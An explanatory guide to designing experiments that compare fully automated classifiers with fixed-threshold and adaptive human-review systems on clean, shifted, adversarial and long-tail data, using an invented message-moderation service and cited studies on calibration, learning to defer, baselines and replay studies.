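# How to design experiments that compare automated classifiers with human review under distribution shift and attack

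## The three systems, the four kinds of data and what a comparison measures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as harmful or harmless messages, scans with or without a tumour, and fraudulent or honest card payments. Organisations use classifiers because they have more cases than their staff can review, and many keep some staff to check part of the output. An experiment can settle how to divide the work between software and staff, at least for the data in the experiment. That division may stop working well when the data change. Sometimes the source of the cases drifts without anyone intending it, which researchers call distribution shift, and sometimes a person sets out to fool the system, which is an attack.

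Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms in the European Union must file a statement of reasons for their content moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion statements for the six months to early September 2026, and the platforms declared 43% of those decisions fully automated. That percentage is uncertain. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports for late 2025. They found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

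This example uses an invented service and made-up numbers. The service screens 10,000 messages a day, 1,000 (10%) of which are harmful, and its staff can review 500 a day. One kind of harmful message, such as messages that recruit people to move stolen money, makes up 1 in 1,000 of all messages, so about ten arrive each day.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers produce a score before a decision. In the example spam filter that Google uses to teach developers, a score of 0.75 means a 75% probability that an email is spam. Someone picks a cut-off, and every email that scores above it goes to the spam folder.

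A false alarm is a harmless case that the system flags, and a miss is a harmful case that it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases let through. Many papers instead give recall, which is the share of harmful cases caught, or one minus the miss rate. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

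Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. At the invented service, a filter that passed every message would be 90% accurate, and one whose only mistakes were missing every money-moving recruiter would be 99.9% accurate. Trujillo and colleagues report that YouTube gave an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of user content. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the system caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items and was still right 98.9% of the time, because at most about 1 item in 100 broke the rules. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

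Two systems can also fail in opposite directions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked a set of language models to flag or pass the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. If those rates carried over to the invented service, each day Llama would raise about 7,600 false alarms for a staff that can read 500 messages, and OLMo would let through about 540 harmful messages.

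A score's usefulness for choosing which cases humans review depends on its calibration as well as its error rates. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95 belong to the class it names. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard repair that rescales each model's confidences using one fitted number, cut the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6 without changing the order of the cases. A service that always reviews its 500 least confident cases would therefore review the same 500 after the repair, but a service that reviews everything below a confidence of 0.8 might review a very different number.

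Calibration also tends to get worse when the data shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which calibration degraded even where accuracy partly held up, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes the same failure in classifiers calibrated on one data source and used on another. This is the main reason to expect a comparison on familiar data to mislead, because after a shift a confidence of 0.8 may no longer correspond to the same accuracy as it did when someone chose the cut-off.

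All these rates depend on a reference label, the answer treated as correct when systems are scored. Reference labels can be wrong or suggest more certainty than is warranted. Hu checked 150 of them by having two language models from different vendors relabel the items, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. That is high, though the two models may make the same mistakes. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* distinguishes data with a single label per case from data that keep the full distribution of human answers. If seven out of ten annotators call a message harmful, a single label counts the other three as wrong.

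The reference labels have to come from people other than the staff who review cases inside the system, preferably people who cannot see what the system decided. If the reviewers also supplied the labels, every case they reviewed would automatically be scored as correct.

### Three ways to divide the work

In a fully automated system, the classifier decides every case without human review. The software compares the classifier's score with the cut-off and either leaves the message up or takes it down.

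In a fixed-threshold system, the classifier decides cases where its confidence exceeds a cut-off set in advance, and people decide the rest. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its own answer, so a score of 0.03 for "harmful" means it is 97% confident that the case is harmless. A single confidence cut-off therefore becomes two cut-offs on the "harmful" score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a system that passes everything below the lower cut-off, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Muric and Minton choose the cut-offs so that the cases sent to reviewers fit a fixed review budget. Their results come from simulated scores and assume that reviewers never err, so they describe a best case.

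*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows the order of steps in a working design. A language model labels the content, and a simpler model then uses its output to estimate the probability that the label is right. The researchers tried cut-offs from 0.35 to 0.70 on a held-out fifth of the training data and chose the one with the lowest combined cost of errors and reviews. They froze that cut-off before running the test data. Tuning it on the test cases would have made the system look better than it is.

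A classifier's accuracy above a cut-off covers only the cases it decides, so the accuracy of the whole system also depends on the people who decide the rest. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a classifier that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a peer review. With a cut-off at 0.80, it decided 79% of cases automatically and got 94.7% of those right. If people got 80% of the remaining cases right (an assumption for illustration), the whole system would be right 91.6% of the time.

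The review rate is the share of cases sent to people, and the review budget is the human time or number of reviews available. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculates the share of posts a staff can cover by multiplying the number of moderators, the hours each works and the posts each reads per hour, then dividing by the number of people who read each post and by the total number of posts. Five people who each read 25 messages an hour for four hours give the invented service its 500 reviews, a review rate of 5%. If two people must read each message, the rate drops to 2.5%.

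The review rate can change even when the cut-offs are fixed. If a shift pushes 900 messages a day into the middle band and reviewers can handle only 500, experimenters have to state whether the other 400 wait for review or are decided by the classifier.

An adaptive system includes human review, and its cut-off, model or routing rule (the rule that decides which cases go to people) changes during use in response to new labels, alarms or workload. In the basic loop that *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes for moderation, the system removes a post or requests a review, collects the reviewer's answer if it requested one, and updates its policy before the next post.

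Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose an algorithm that decides whether to send a post to a reviewer by weighing the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier against the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post might therefore be reviewed when the queue is short but not when it is long. They also note that in all such systems, only reviewed posts get labels. The system therefore learns only from posts it selected for review, and its confident mistakes can go undetected unless reviewers also see some cases it would otherwise have decided alone.

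A system can adapt without changing its classifier. *PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) leaves an intrusion detector unchanged and adapts only the review queue. Reviewers start with pairs of cases. One case in each pair comes from the existing queue of least confident predictions, and the other comes from outside the queue and is marked as odd by a separate score. If the outside cases contain more of the detector's errors, the remaining ones replace their partners in the queue. Otherwise the queue stays the same. Every case that reviewers read in this process counts against the review budget. Any fair test of an adaptive system needs this rule, because reviews used for learning could have been used to catch errors.

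### Four kinds of data

Clean data are test cases drawn from the same source as the data used to build and tune the classifier. For the invented service, these are messages from the same months and users as the tuning set, held back until the test.

Shifted data are test cases that come from a different source than the tuning data, with nobody trying to cause errors. For example, the service opens in a second country, where messages contain new slang. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) separates three kinds of shift: the inputs change (the slang), the mix of labels changes (harmful messages rise from 10% to 20%), or the relation between inputs and labels changes (the service rewrites its rules, and a message that was acceptable no longer is). The paper also cautions that measuring these changes on a finite sample cannot prove which of them caused a drop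 in performance. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects such shifts from real applications into a benchmark.

Adversarial data are test cases made or chosen by someone trying to cause errors. For example, a sender whose messages keep getting removed might replace letters with look-alike symbols and continue using whichever spelling gets through.

Long-tail data are cases of kinds so rare that an ordinary sample holds few or none. For example, a random sample of 1,000 messages would hold about one from the recruiters for stolen money. Medical imaging has the best-documented failures of this type. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the class labels did not separate. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions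 in pathology* (2022) therefore advises scoring each relevant subset separately. Finding the subsets is hard because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, the ones that matter often don't match the information the developers recorded.

The categories overlap. Tao and Jiang test on kinds of network attack that were absent from training, which the detector can misclassify as ordinary traffic with high confidence. Under the definitions above, this traffic counts as shifted data if nobody shaped it to evade a detector, even though an attacker produced it. If someone did shape it to evade a detector, it is adversarial, and if it is also scarce, it could count as long-tail data too. Experimenters should write down the rule for assigning such cases before seeing any scores.

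### Twelve cells and two questions

Testing each of the three systems on each of the four kinds of data gives a grid of twelve cells. The grid below shows the percentage of harmful messages caught in the invented service, with the false-alarm rate held equal across the systems within each column.

| System | Clean | Shifted | Adversarial | Long-tail | Plain average | Average weighted by traffic |
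|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 90 | 78 | 60 | 40 | 67 | 87.9 |
| Fixed-threshold | 94 | 84 | 64 | 42 | 71 | 92.0 |
| Adaptive | 93 | 90 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 91.6 |

Reading down a column shows which system does better on one kind of data. The comparison is fair only if the systems classify the same cases and are scored against the same reference labels, the two with reviewers have the same review budget, and the automated system is a strong baseline. On shifted data, the fixed-threshold system beats the automated one by 6 points.

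It is tempting to conclude that human review protects against shift. But the fixed-threshold system also wins on clean data, by 4 points, so most of its lead was there before anything shifted. Whether the lead changes between kinds of data is a separate question, and it needs four cells. Write "hybrid" for whichever system with human review is under test:

(hybrid minus automated on shifted data) minus (hybrid minus automated on clean data)

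For the fixed-threshold system this is (84 − 78) − (94 − 90), or +2 points. For the adaptive system it is (90 − 78) − (93 − 90), or +9. With long-tail data instead of shifted data, the fixed-threshold system's result is (42 − 40) − (94 − 90), or −2, because review still helps with the rare kind of message but less than with ordinary messages. The two questions can have different answers, so a study that reports only one answer leaves the other unknown.

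This difference of differences depends on the scale. In points caught, fixed-threshold review helps more under shift (6 points, against 4 on clean data). But as a share of the automated system's misses, review removes more on clean data, where misses fall from 10 to 6 (40%), than on shifted data, where they fall from 22 to 16 (27%). Points are the right scale for measuring how many harmful messages reach users, and the proportion is the right one for claims about how well reviewers find the classifier's errors. The experimenter has to choose the scale in advance to avoid picking whichever one favours a preferred system after seeing the results.

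### Why one average will not do

The adaptive system has the highest unweighted average across the four cells, at 72, compared with 71 and 67 for the other two. But it is the worst of the three at catching the recruiters, behind even the classifier alone. That could happen if the service kept retraining the model on recent reviews, very few of which involved this rare kind of case.

The plain average treats the four kinds of data as equally important, which nobody at the service believes. Suppose that of the 1,000 harmful messages a day, 900 resemble the tuning data, 60 come from the new country, 30 are disguised and 10 come from the recruiters. With those weights the fixed-threshold system moves into the lead, 92.0 to 91.6, although no system has changed. The drawback of weighting by traffic is that the long-tail cell, which holds the recruiters' messages, counts for only 1% of the score,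 so the fixed-threshold system could miss all of them and lose less than half a point.

Other formulas have the same problem. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) discusses ranking the systems within each task and averaging the ranks, which removes the effect of unequal score ranges. In the grid above, this puts the fixed-threshold system first, with an average rank of 1.5 against 1.75 for the adaptive one. But it discards the size of each gap, including the adaptive system's 11-point loss in the long-tail cell. Some formulas also weight tasks in ways that are hard to see. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a benchmark of 498 programming tasks scored by harmonic mean, an average that very low values dominate. It found that each submission's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score.

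An average weighted by traffic is still useful, because it estimates how many harmful messages get through on a typical day. If the service cares most about the recruiters, it should set a minimum catch rate for that cell before the test and reject any system that falls below it, even if its average is high.

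## What theory says about when review helps, and which baselines are fair

The oldest result on when a machine should hand over a case comes from Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decline to answer, or reject a case. Rejecting lowers the error rate, but somebody has to handle the rejected cases. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), Hellman and Raviv state that the system should reject a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error. If a wrong decision costs the invented message service 1 unit and a review costs 0.2, the service should review every message on which the classifier is less than 80% sure. At 75%, the classifier's decision has an expected cost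 of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for a review.

Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to send a case to review when the best automatic decision has a higher expected loss than a review. Suppose the loss is 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. A message with a 10% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 1 if it stays up and 0.9 if it comes down, so it should go to a person even though the classifier is 90% confident that it is harmless. With these losses, the review band runs from a 5% to a 50% chance of harm. Muric and Minton likewise find that the band is centred on 50% when the goal is accuracy but can move when the goal is F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.

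Many services can't put a price on a review but do know how many their staff can do. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies the problem with a limit on the review rate instead of a price. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions, and a third that caps the error rate on the cases the classifier decides, can be solved by ranking cases by expected loss and sending the worst to reviewers. The versions differ only in where they set the cut-off and in the random draw for cases tied at it. A service with 500 reviews a day can therefore review its 500 riskiest messages without pricing a review. The proof assumes that the service knows the true probabilities, but with a fixed number of reviews, it only needs to rank the cases correctly.

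### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer is equally reliable on all of them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dropped that assumption in an approach called learning to defer. Its loss counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's errors on the cases it hands over. The best rule sends a case to the reviewer if, given the information available to the system, the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top answer.

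Suppose the service has one review left and two messages waiting. One uses slang that nobody on the staff knows, so the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and a reviewer has a 55% chance. On the other, the classifier has an 85% chance, but a reviewer who can see the sender's history has a 98% chance. Chow's rule sends the slang message to review because the classifier is less confident about it, even though review makes a correct decision slightly less likely. Learning to defer sends the other message, where the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to be right. But this requires the system to predict how well reviewers will do, often without access to the information they will use.

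*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the exact condition under which a classifier's confidence is enough to decide which cases to pass on. It studies passing them to a second model rather than a human reviewer, but the mathematics is closely related. Routing by confidence is optimal if the first model's confidence ranks cases in the same order as its advantage over the second model. This holds when the second model makes errors at the same rate everywhere. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, good at some kinds of case and poor at others, or when the relation between inputs and labels shifts after training. Human moderators are often specialists, since few read every language on a platform.

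### The gain from review

An identity gives the size of the benefit from review. Let r be the review rate, and divide the test cases into those the system sends to people and those the classifier decides.

Accuracy with review = (1 − r) × (classifier accuracy on kept cases) + r × (human accuracy on routed cases)

Accuracy under full automation = (1 − r) × (classifier accuracy on kept cases) + r × (classifier accuracy on routed cases)

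The kept cases contribute the same amount to both lines, so they cancel in the subtraction:

**Gain = r × (human accuracy on routed cases − classifier accuracy on routed cases)**

Suppose the service's classifier is right on 97% of all messages and its staff would be right on 94%. The service sends staff the 5% of messages on which the classifier is least confident. On these, the classifier is right 60% of the time and people 80%. Review therefore raises overall accuracy by 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.01, from 97% to 98%, although the reviewers are worse than the classifier on average. That is 100 more correct decisions a day. If the service picked the same number of messages at random, accuracy would change by 0.05 × (0.94 − 0.97) = −0.0015, a loss of 0.15 percentage points or 15 correct decisions a day.

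Using the reviewers' overall accuracy of 94% in the first calculation gives a gain of 1.7 points, which is too high because messages that confuse the classifier tend to confuse people too. An experiment by Mozannar and Sontag shows this effect on photographs. They simulated a reviewer by drawing answers from the labels that crowdworkers had given each image, and this reviewer was right 95.2% of the time overall. Their system classified 51.7% of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and sent the rest to the reviewer. The combined accuracy was 96.3%, which implies that the reviewer was right on only about 93% of the images it received.

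The identity also limits what better reviewers could achieve. The service's classifier makes 300 errors a day, 200 of them among the 500 routed messages and 100 among the 9,500 it keeps. Perfect reviewers would raise accuracy by 2 percentage points, but the 100 errors among the kept messages would remain. An attacker who gets the classifier to make confident mistakes moves errors from the routed group to the kept group, where reviewers can't correct them because they don't see those messages.

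The same arithmetic gives the change in recall when applied only to harmful messages. If the service routes 100 of its 1,000 harmful messages to staff, who catch 90 of them where the classifier would have caught 50, recall rises by 4 percentage points. Applying the arithmetic to harmless messages gives the change in false alarms. It also works within each group of users, and the effect on one group can differ from the average. Mozannar and Sontag studied tweets that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference in rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.449 for a system that combined the two by comparing their confidence.

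To use the identity, an experimenter needs both the human's answer and the classifier's answer on every routed case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that an experimenter with both answers can compute the effect of deferral for each routed case and average it over any group. It also shows that if the service recorded only the human's answer, the experimenter can compare cases just on either side of the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. This estimates the effect of review near the cut-off, but not on the most uncertain cases. Saving the classifier's answer on routed cases takes almost no extra resources, and a service should start doing so before the experiment.

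### Six baselines

A gain over one weak alternative could have several causes, and each baseline rules out one of them. The table continues the example, where we also assume that the human reviewers and the classifier are both wrong on 100 messages a day, and that a second model is right on 75% of the routed messages.

| Arrangement | Messages people review per day | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, best cut-off | 0 | 97.00 |
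| People alone | 10,000 | 94.00 |
| Random routing | 500 | 96.85 |
| Confidence routing | 500 | 98.00 |
| Automated second opinion on the 500 least confident | 0 | 97.75 |
| Oracle routing | 200 | 99.00 |

The classifier-only baseline needs the cut-off that works best without review. Developers often tune the cut-offs of the system with review but leave the baseline's cut-off at its default. If the default gave 96% accuracy here, review would seem to add 2 points, but 1 of those points would come from tuning the cut-off.

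This baseline should also be a classifier trained to work alone. Some methods for learning to defer train the classifier and the routing rule together, so the classifier can end up weak on cases that the reviewer handles well. That may be good for the whole system, but it makes the classifier a poor stand-in for full automation. Joint training can also harm the classifier by accident. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that under one common training method, an example that six of eight experts get right has seven times its normal influence, so training concentrates on easy cases. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs stayed stable as the number of experts grew, preserved rare specialists and beat a standalone classifier on every real dataset. A rival could have failed on either of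 the first two counts, so this does not show that every rival lost to the standalone classifier. But a system with experts can evidently do worse than a classifier alone, and comparing deferral methods only with each other would not reveal this.

Having people review every case would take 10,000 reviews a day, twenty times the service's budget, so people alone is only a reference point for accuracy. If a combined system is no more accurate than people alone, the classifier is saving labour without improving decisions. In the photograph experiment, the system that compared confidences reached 95.1%, give or take 0.4, about the same as the simulated reviewer's 95.2% alone. It used the reviewer for only a fifth of the images, which could still make it well worth using, but it didn't achieve complementarity, in which people and classifier together beat the better of the two alone.

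A random-routing baseline separates the value of having reviewers from the value of choosing their cases well. In the example, random routing loses 0.15 points and confidence routing gains 1, so choosing cases by confidence adds 1.15 points over choosing them at random. If a service's reviewers beat the classifier on almost everything, random routing would also produce a gain, and less of the gain from confidence routing would be due to how it chooses cases.

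Confidence routing is the baseline a more elaborate rule has to beat. In the tweet experiment, with a simulated reviewer who made more errors on African-American English, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 92.9%, the confidence method 92.4%, and the classifier alone an average of 89.5%. The confidence method therefore achieved most of the improvement. It used a second model to predict when the reviewer would be right, which makes it a stronger baseline than sorting by the classifier's confidence. The amount of training data also matters. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's method led the confidence method by about 1 point on average with the full training set, and by nearly 8 points in a test with 2,000 training images.

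Oracle routing sends each case to whichever of the classifier or the reviewer gets it right. No real system can match it, because it needs the answers in advance. For the service, oracle routing would send people the 200 messages that they get right and the classifier gets wrong, and gain 2 points. Confidence routing gains half as much. If the oracle gained only 0.2 points, there would be little reason to develop a better routing rule. When the fixable errors outnumber the available reviews, the oracle must also stay within the review budget. The meaning of "oracle" is worth checking in each paper, since Mozannar and Sontag's "oracle" for tweets is given the reviewer's error rate for each group but not who will be right on a particular tweet.

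The last baseline replaces the reviewer with software, such as a larger model or several further passes through the same one, on a budget equal to the cost of the reviews. The service's 500 reviews take 20 hours of staff time, so the software's budget is the cost of those hours. In the example, the software gains 0.75 points and the reviewers gain 1 point, so only a quarter of a point of the reviewers' gain depends on their being human. Without this baseline, an experimenter can't tell whether human judgement helped or whether any second look at the hard cases would have helped as much. The result may change under attack, because two models trained on similar data can fail on the same disguised message.

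### What has to match

The identity works because the same classifier decides the kept cases in both systems. If the systems use different classifiers, a second term appears:

Gain = r × (human accuracy − automated system's accuracy, both on routed cases) + (1 − r) × (combined system's classifier accuracy − automated system's accuracy, both on kept cases)

When 95% of cases are in the kept group, small differences between the classifiers matter a lot. If the combined system uses a newer model that is half a point better on kept cases, that model adds 0.475 points without any help from reviewers. This is nearly half the gain from review in the running example. The base model therefore has to be the same, unless the experiment is testing joint training, in which case the results should include both terms.

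The systems being compared must have access to the same tuning data too. A system with review needs labelled cases to set its cut-offs, and learning to defer also needs a record of reviewers' decisions. If the service labels 2,000 extra messages for this, the automated system should be able to use those labels for training or for choosing its own cut-off. An adaptive system keeps collecting labels during the test, so the systems compared with it need equal access to those labels.

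Matching the review budget means counting minutes as well as cases. Two systems may each send 500 cases to reviewers, but if one sends long conversations that take five minutes each and the other sends short posts that take one, the first uses five times as much labour. The time reviewers spend on training, second readings and appeals also counts.

Reviewers often see things that the classifier doesn't, such as a sender's earlier messages or a patient's notes, so a gain from review may come from the extra information. Giving the classifier the same fields might then be the easiest way to get that gain. An experimenter can test this by adding an automated system with access to everything on the reviewer's screen. Where privacy rules or technical limits keep the information from the classifier, the unequal comparison is realistic, but the report should attribute the gain to reviewers with that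 information.

### Why to plot a curve

Even with all of this matched, comparing methods at only one review rate each can mislead. In the photograph experiment, Mozannar and Sontag's best method scored 96.3% and the confidence method 95.1%, but the first sent about 48% of the images to the reviewer and the second about 21%. They did not penalize deferrals, so each method settled on its own review rate. That suits a study of which method makes the fewest errors, but it doesn't show which makes better use of a given number of reviews, because the higher-scoring method had more than twice as many.

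The remedy is to vary the review rate and plot the whole system's accuracy at each rate. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy with no review and ends at the reviewers' accuracy when they decide everything. Random routing gives a straight line between them, from 97% down to 94% at the service. A good routing rule produces a curve that rises above this line, then comes down to the same endpoint.

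The slope at any point is the difference between human and classifier accuracy on the next cases sent to review. Suppose the service doubles its staff and reviews another 500 messages, on which the classifier is right 88% of the time and people 85%. The extra reviews lower accuracy by 0.15 points, so the total gain drops from 1 point to 0.85. The best review rate is where the two accuracies meet, and reviewing more than that makes the service's decisions worse. Muric and Minton's curve never turns down because they assume perfect reviewers.

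Many papers on rejection use a related plot, the risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate on the cases the classifier keeps against the share it keeps. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area equals the expected error when the share of kept cases is picked uniformly at random. If a service can review at most 5% of its messages, 95% of those random picks would require more staff than it has. The curve also leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. A comparison of whole systems should score every case, including those sent to reviewers, and cover only review rates that the organisation has the staff for, with the planned rate marked in advance.

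### Choosing the better single party

Claims of complementarity require comparing the human-classifier team with whichever does better alone, people or the classifier. Meta-analysts of experiments on people working with AI also use this baseline. Scoring both on the test data and keeping the higher score tends to overstate the baseline, because test scores are partly luck, and good luck is more likely than bad to have affected the higher one.

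Suppose human reviewers and a classifier each have a true accuracy of 90%, make errors independently, and are tested on 400 cases. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.1. The higher score will average 90% plus 0.4 times 2.1 points, or about 90.8%. If that score is the baseline, a combined system that is truly 0.8 points better than both will on average look no better than the baseline. With only 50 cases, as a long-tail cell may have, the upward bias in the baseline is about 2.4 points. The bias shrinks when either the reviewers or the classifier are clearly better, because chance then seldom changes which one scores higher.

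The remedy is to choose the better party on separate data, such as the tuning set, and use only that party's test score as the baseline. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, proved bounds on how much worse a classification rule selected on a test sample can be than the best rule available. Selecting on a sample is therefore sound, and the bias comes from reporting the winner's score on that same sample. Selecting on separate data has a smaller drawback, since the experimenter may pick the wrong party. If one party is truly one percentage point better and the selection set has 400 cases, this happens about a third of the time and lowers the baseline by about a third of a point on average. Reporting both parties' test scores lets readers see whether the choice mattered.

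The same bias can favour review. If a team tries ten routing rules on the test data and reports the best result, luck inflates its system's score, and does so more than if the team had tried only two.

### When the reviewer sees the classifier's answer

In learning to defer, the reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the classifier's answer, but it may when reviewers see that answer, as they do in many services. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who sees an AI recommendation on every case and combines it with their own evidence. In this model, the benefit of assistance is the value of the new information in the recommendation, minus a penalty for using it badly.

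A second opinion can add a lot when it draws on new information. In one example, a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. One positive result raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. Two positives raise it to 83% if they rely on independent evidence, but if the doctor and the AI both read the same X-ray, the second positive may add almost nothing.

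Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. A reviewer sees a suspicious link, the classifier flags the message because of the same link, and the reviewer counts this as two reasons for removing it. The model represents the overlap as a number v, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It measures each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher value is better. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's. Rearranged, the condition for the AI alone to beat the assisted person is:

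h × (p + h + a) < 2 × v × a × (p + a)

For the AI alone to be the best of the three options, it must also be more precise than the person working alone. With no overlap, the right-hand side is zero, so the assisted person always does better than the AI alone. With some overlap, the right-hand side grows faster as the AI improves. Take p = h = 1 and v = 0.45. At an AI precision of 1.2, the expected squared error is 0.50 for the person alone, 0.45 for the AI alone and 0.42 for the assisted person. The two together do better than either alone, which is complementarity. At a precision of 2, the error is 0.33 for the AI alone and 0.36 for the assisted person. Assistance now helps the person more than it did at 1.2, but adding the person to the AI increases the error. The AI alone becomes better than the assisted person at a precision of about 1.55.

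Greater overlap narrows the range of AI precision over which the assisted person is the best option. With the same p and h, an overlap of 0.67 gives a range of 0.68 to 1.10. Below that range, the person does worse with the recommendation than alone. Once overlap exceeds 0.75, the assisted person is never the best option.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This conclusion depends on their assumption that people make a particular mistake when combining evidence, since a person who combined it perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. It also requires some overlap in the evidence, and an AI with enough evidence to reach the precision threshold for automation, because their model caps the AI's precision at what its evidence can support.

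The other assumptions are also strong. The analysis assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, that the person knows exactly how reliable each source is, and that the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves. It measures loss as squared error, whereas a moderation service counts right and wrong decisions. It also leaves out routing, so the threshold of 1.55 does not apply to a service that shows reviewers only its 500 least certain messages. The analysis involved no human subjects, and the overlap in real review work still has to be measured.

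The gain identity still holds when reviewers see the classifier's answer, as long as the experimenter measures human accuracy on reviewers who saw the same screen. If the experimenter uses the accuracy of unaided reviewers instead, even the sign of the estimated gain could be wrong.

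## Replaying recorded human decisions

A replay study uses the answers that people and a classifier have already given to the same cases to compute what a combined system would have decided. The replay needs no new human review, so researchers can easily compare many routing rules. They have run replays on hundreds of thousands of medical scans.

### How a replay works

Suppose the message service wants to test confidence routing before it changes anything. It draws 4,000 past messages and has a staff member answer each one without seeing the classifier's answer. It runs the classifier on the same messages and records each answer and confidence. It sets aside 1,600 messages for tuning, tries every cut-off on them, and keeps the one that makes the combined decisions most accurate.

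The service then applies the fixed cut-off to the other 2,400 messages. The combined system uses the classifier's answer when the classifier's confidence exceeds the cut-off, and the staff member's recorded answer otherwise. The service scores these answers against the reference labels to measure the combined system's accuracy.

The same records can also be used to score random routing, oracle routing, the classifier alone and the staff alone, and to plot accuracy at every review rate. Testing another routing rule takes only computing time, so the main expense is collecting the human answers. At a review rate of 5%, the combined system uses 120 of the 2,400 staff answers in the test set, and the other 2,280 are used only for the baselines.

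### A replay on nine kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a replay to test whether people could still help a model that is much more accurate than they are. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some questions test graduate-level science, and others ask for facts that a web search can find or for details from a long story. In three of the datasets, the question is whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript is suspicious. The human answers came from 420 lay raters. Three to five of them answered each question and stated their confidence.

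The classifier was GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which answered each question 20 times. Its most frequent answer counted as its decision, and its confidence was the average confidence it stated when giving that answer. The researchers dropped one dataset on which the model scored 98.3%, because there were almost no errors to correct. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate confidence and choose cut-offs, and the other 952 as the test set.

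They compared three routing rules. The simplest uses the human answer when the model's confidence is below a cut-off. The second also requires the human's confidence to be above a separate cut-off, and the third requires it to be at least as high as the model's. The two rules that use human confidence can only be applied after a person has answered, so the share of questions that end with a human answer, between 1% and 7%, understates how many reviews such a system would need.

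The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, the human majority 49.9%, and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's gain of 0.4 points is four questions out of 952. Three came from the web-search dataset and one from the graduate-science dataset, where the right answer was always listed as Option 1. On every other dataset, the best hybrids scored the same as the model alone. Xu and colleagues reported whichever of the three rules scored best on the test set, which tends to overstate the hybrid's accuracy, but the weakest rule still reached 69.2%. They also say the study was too small to detect a gain of this size.

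### Why people added so little

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Oracle routing would therefore have scored about 78%, and the hybrid achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain over the model alone. The accuracy figures imply that the model was right and people wrong on about 28% of questions. A rule that sends questions to people without being able to tell these two groups apart loses about three right answers for each one it gains.

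The model's confidence did little to separate them. Xu and colleagues looked at the questions on which the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of most datasets. These questions were hard for people too. On the 122 in the test set, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%, so by the gain identity, sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy.

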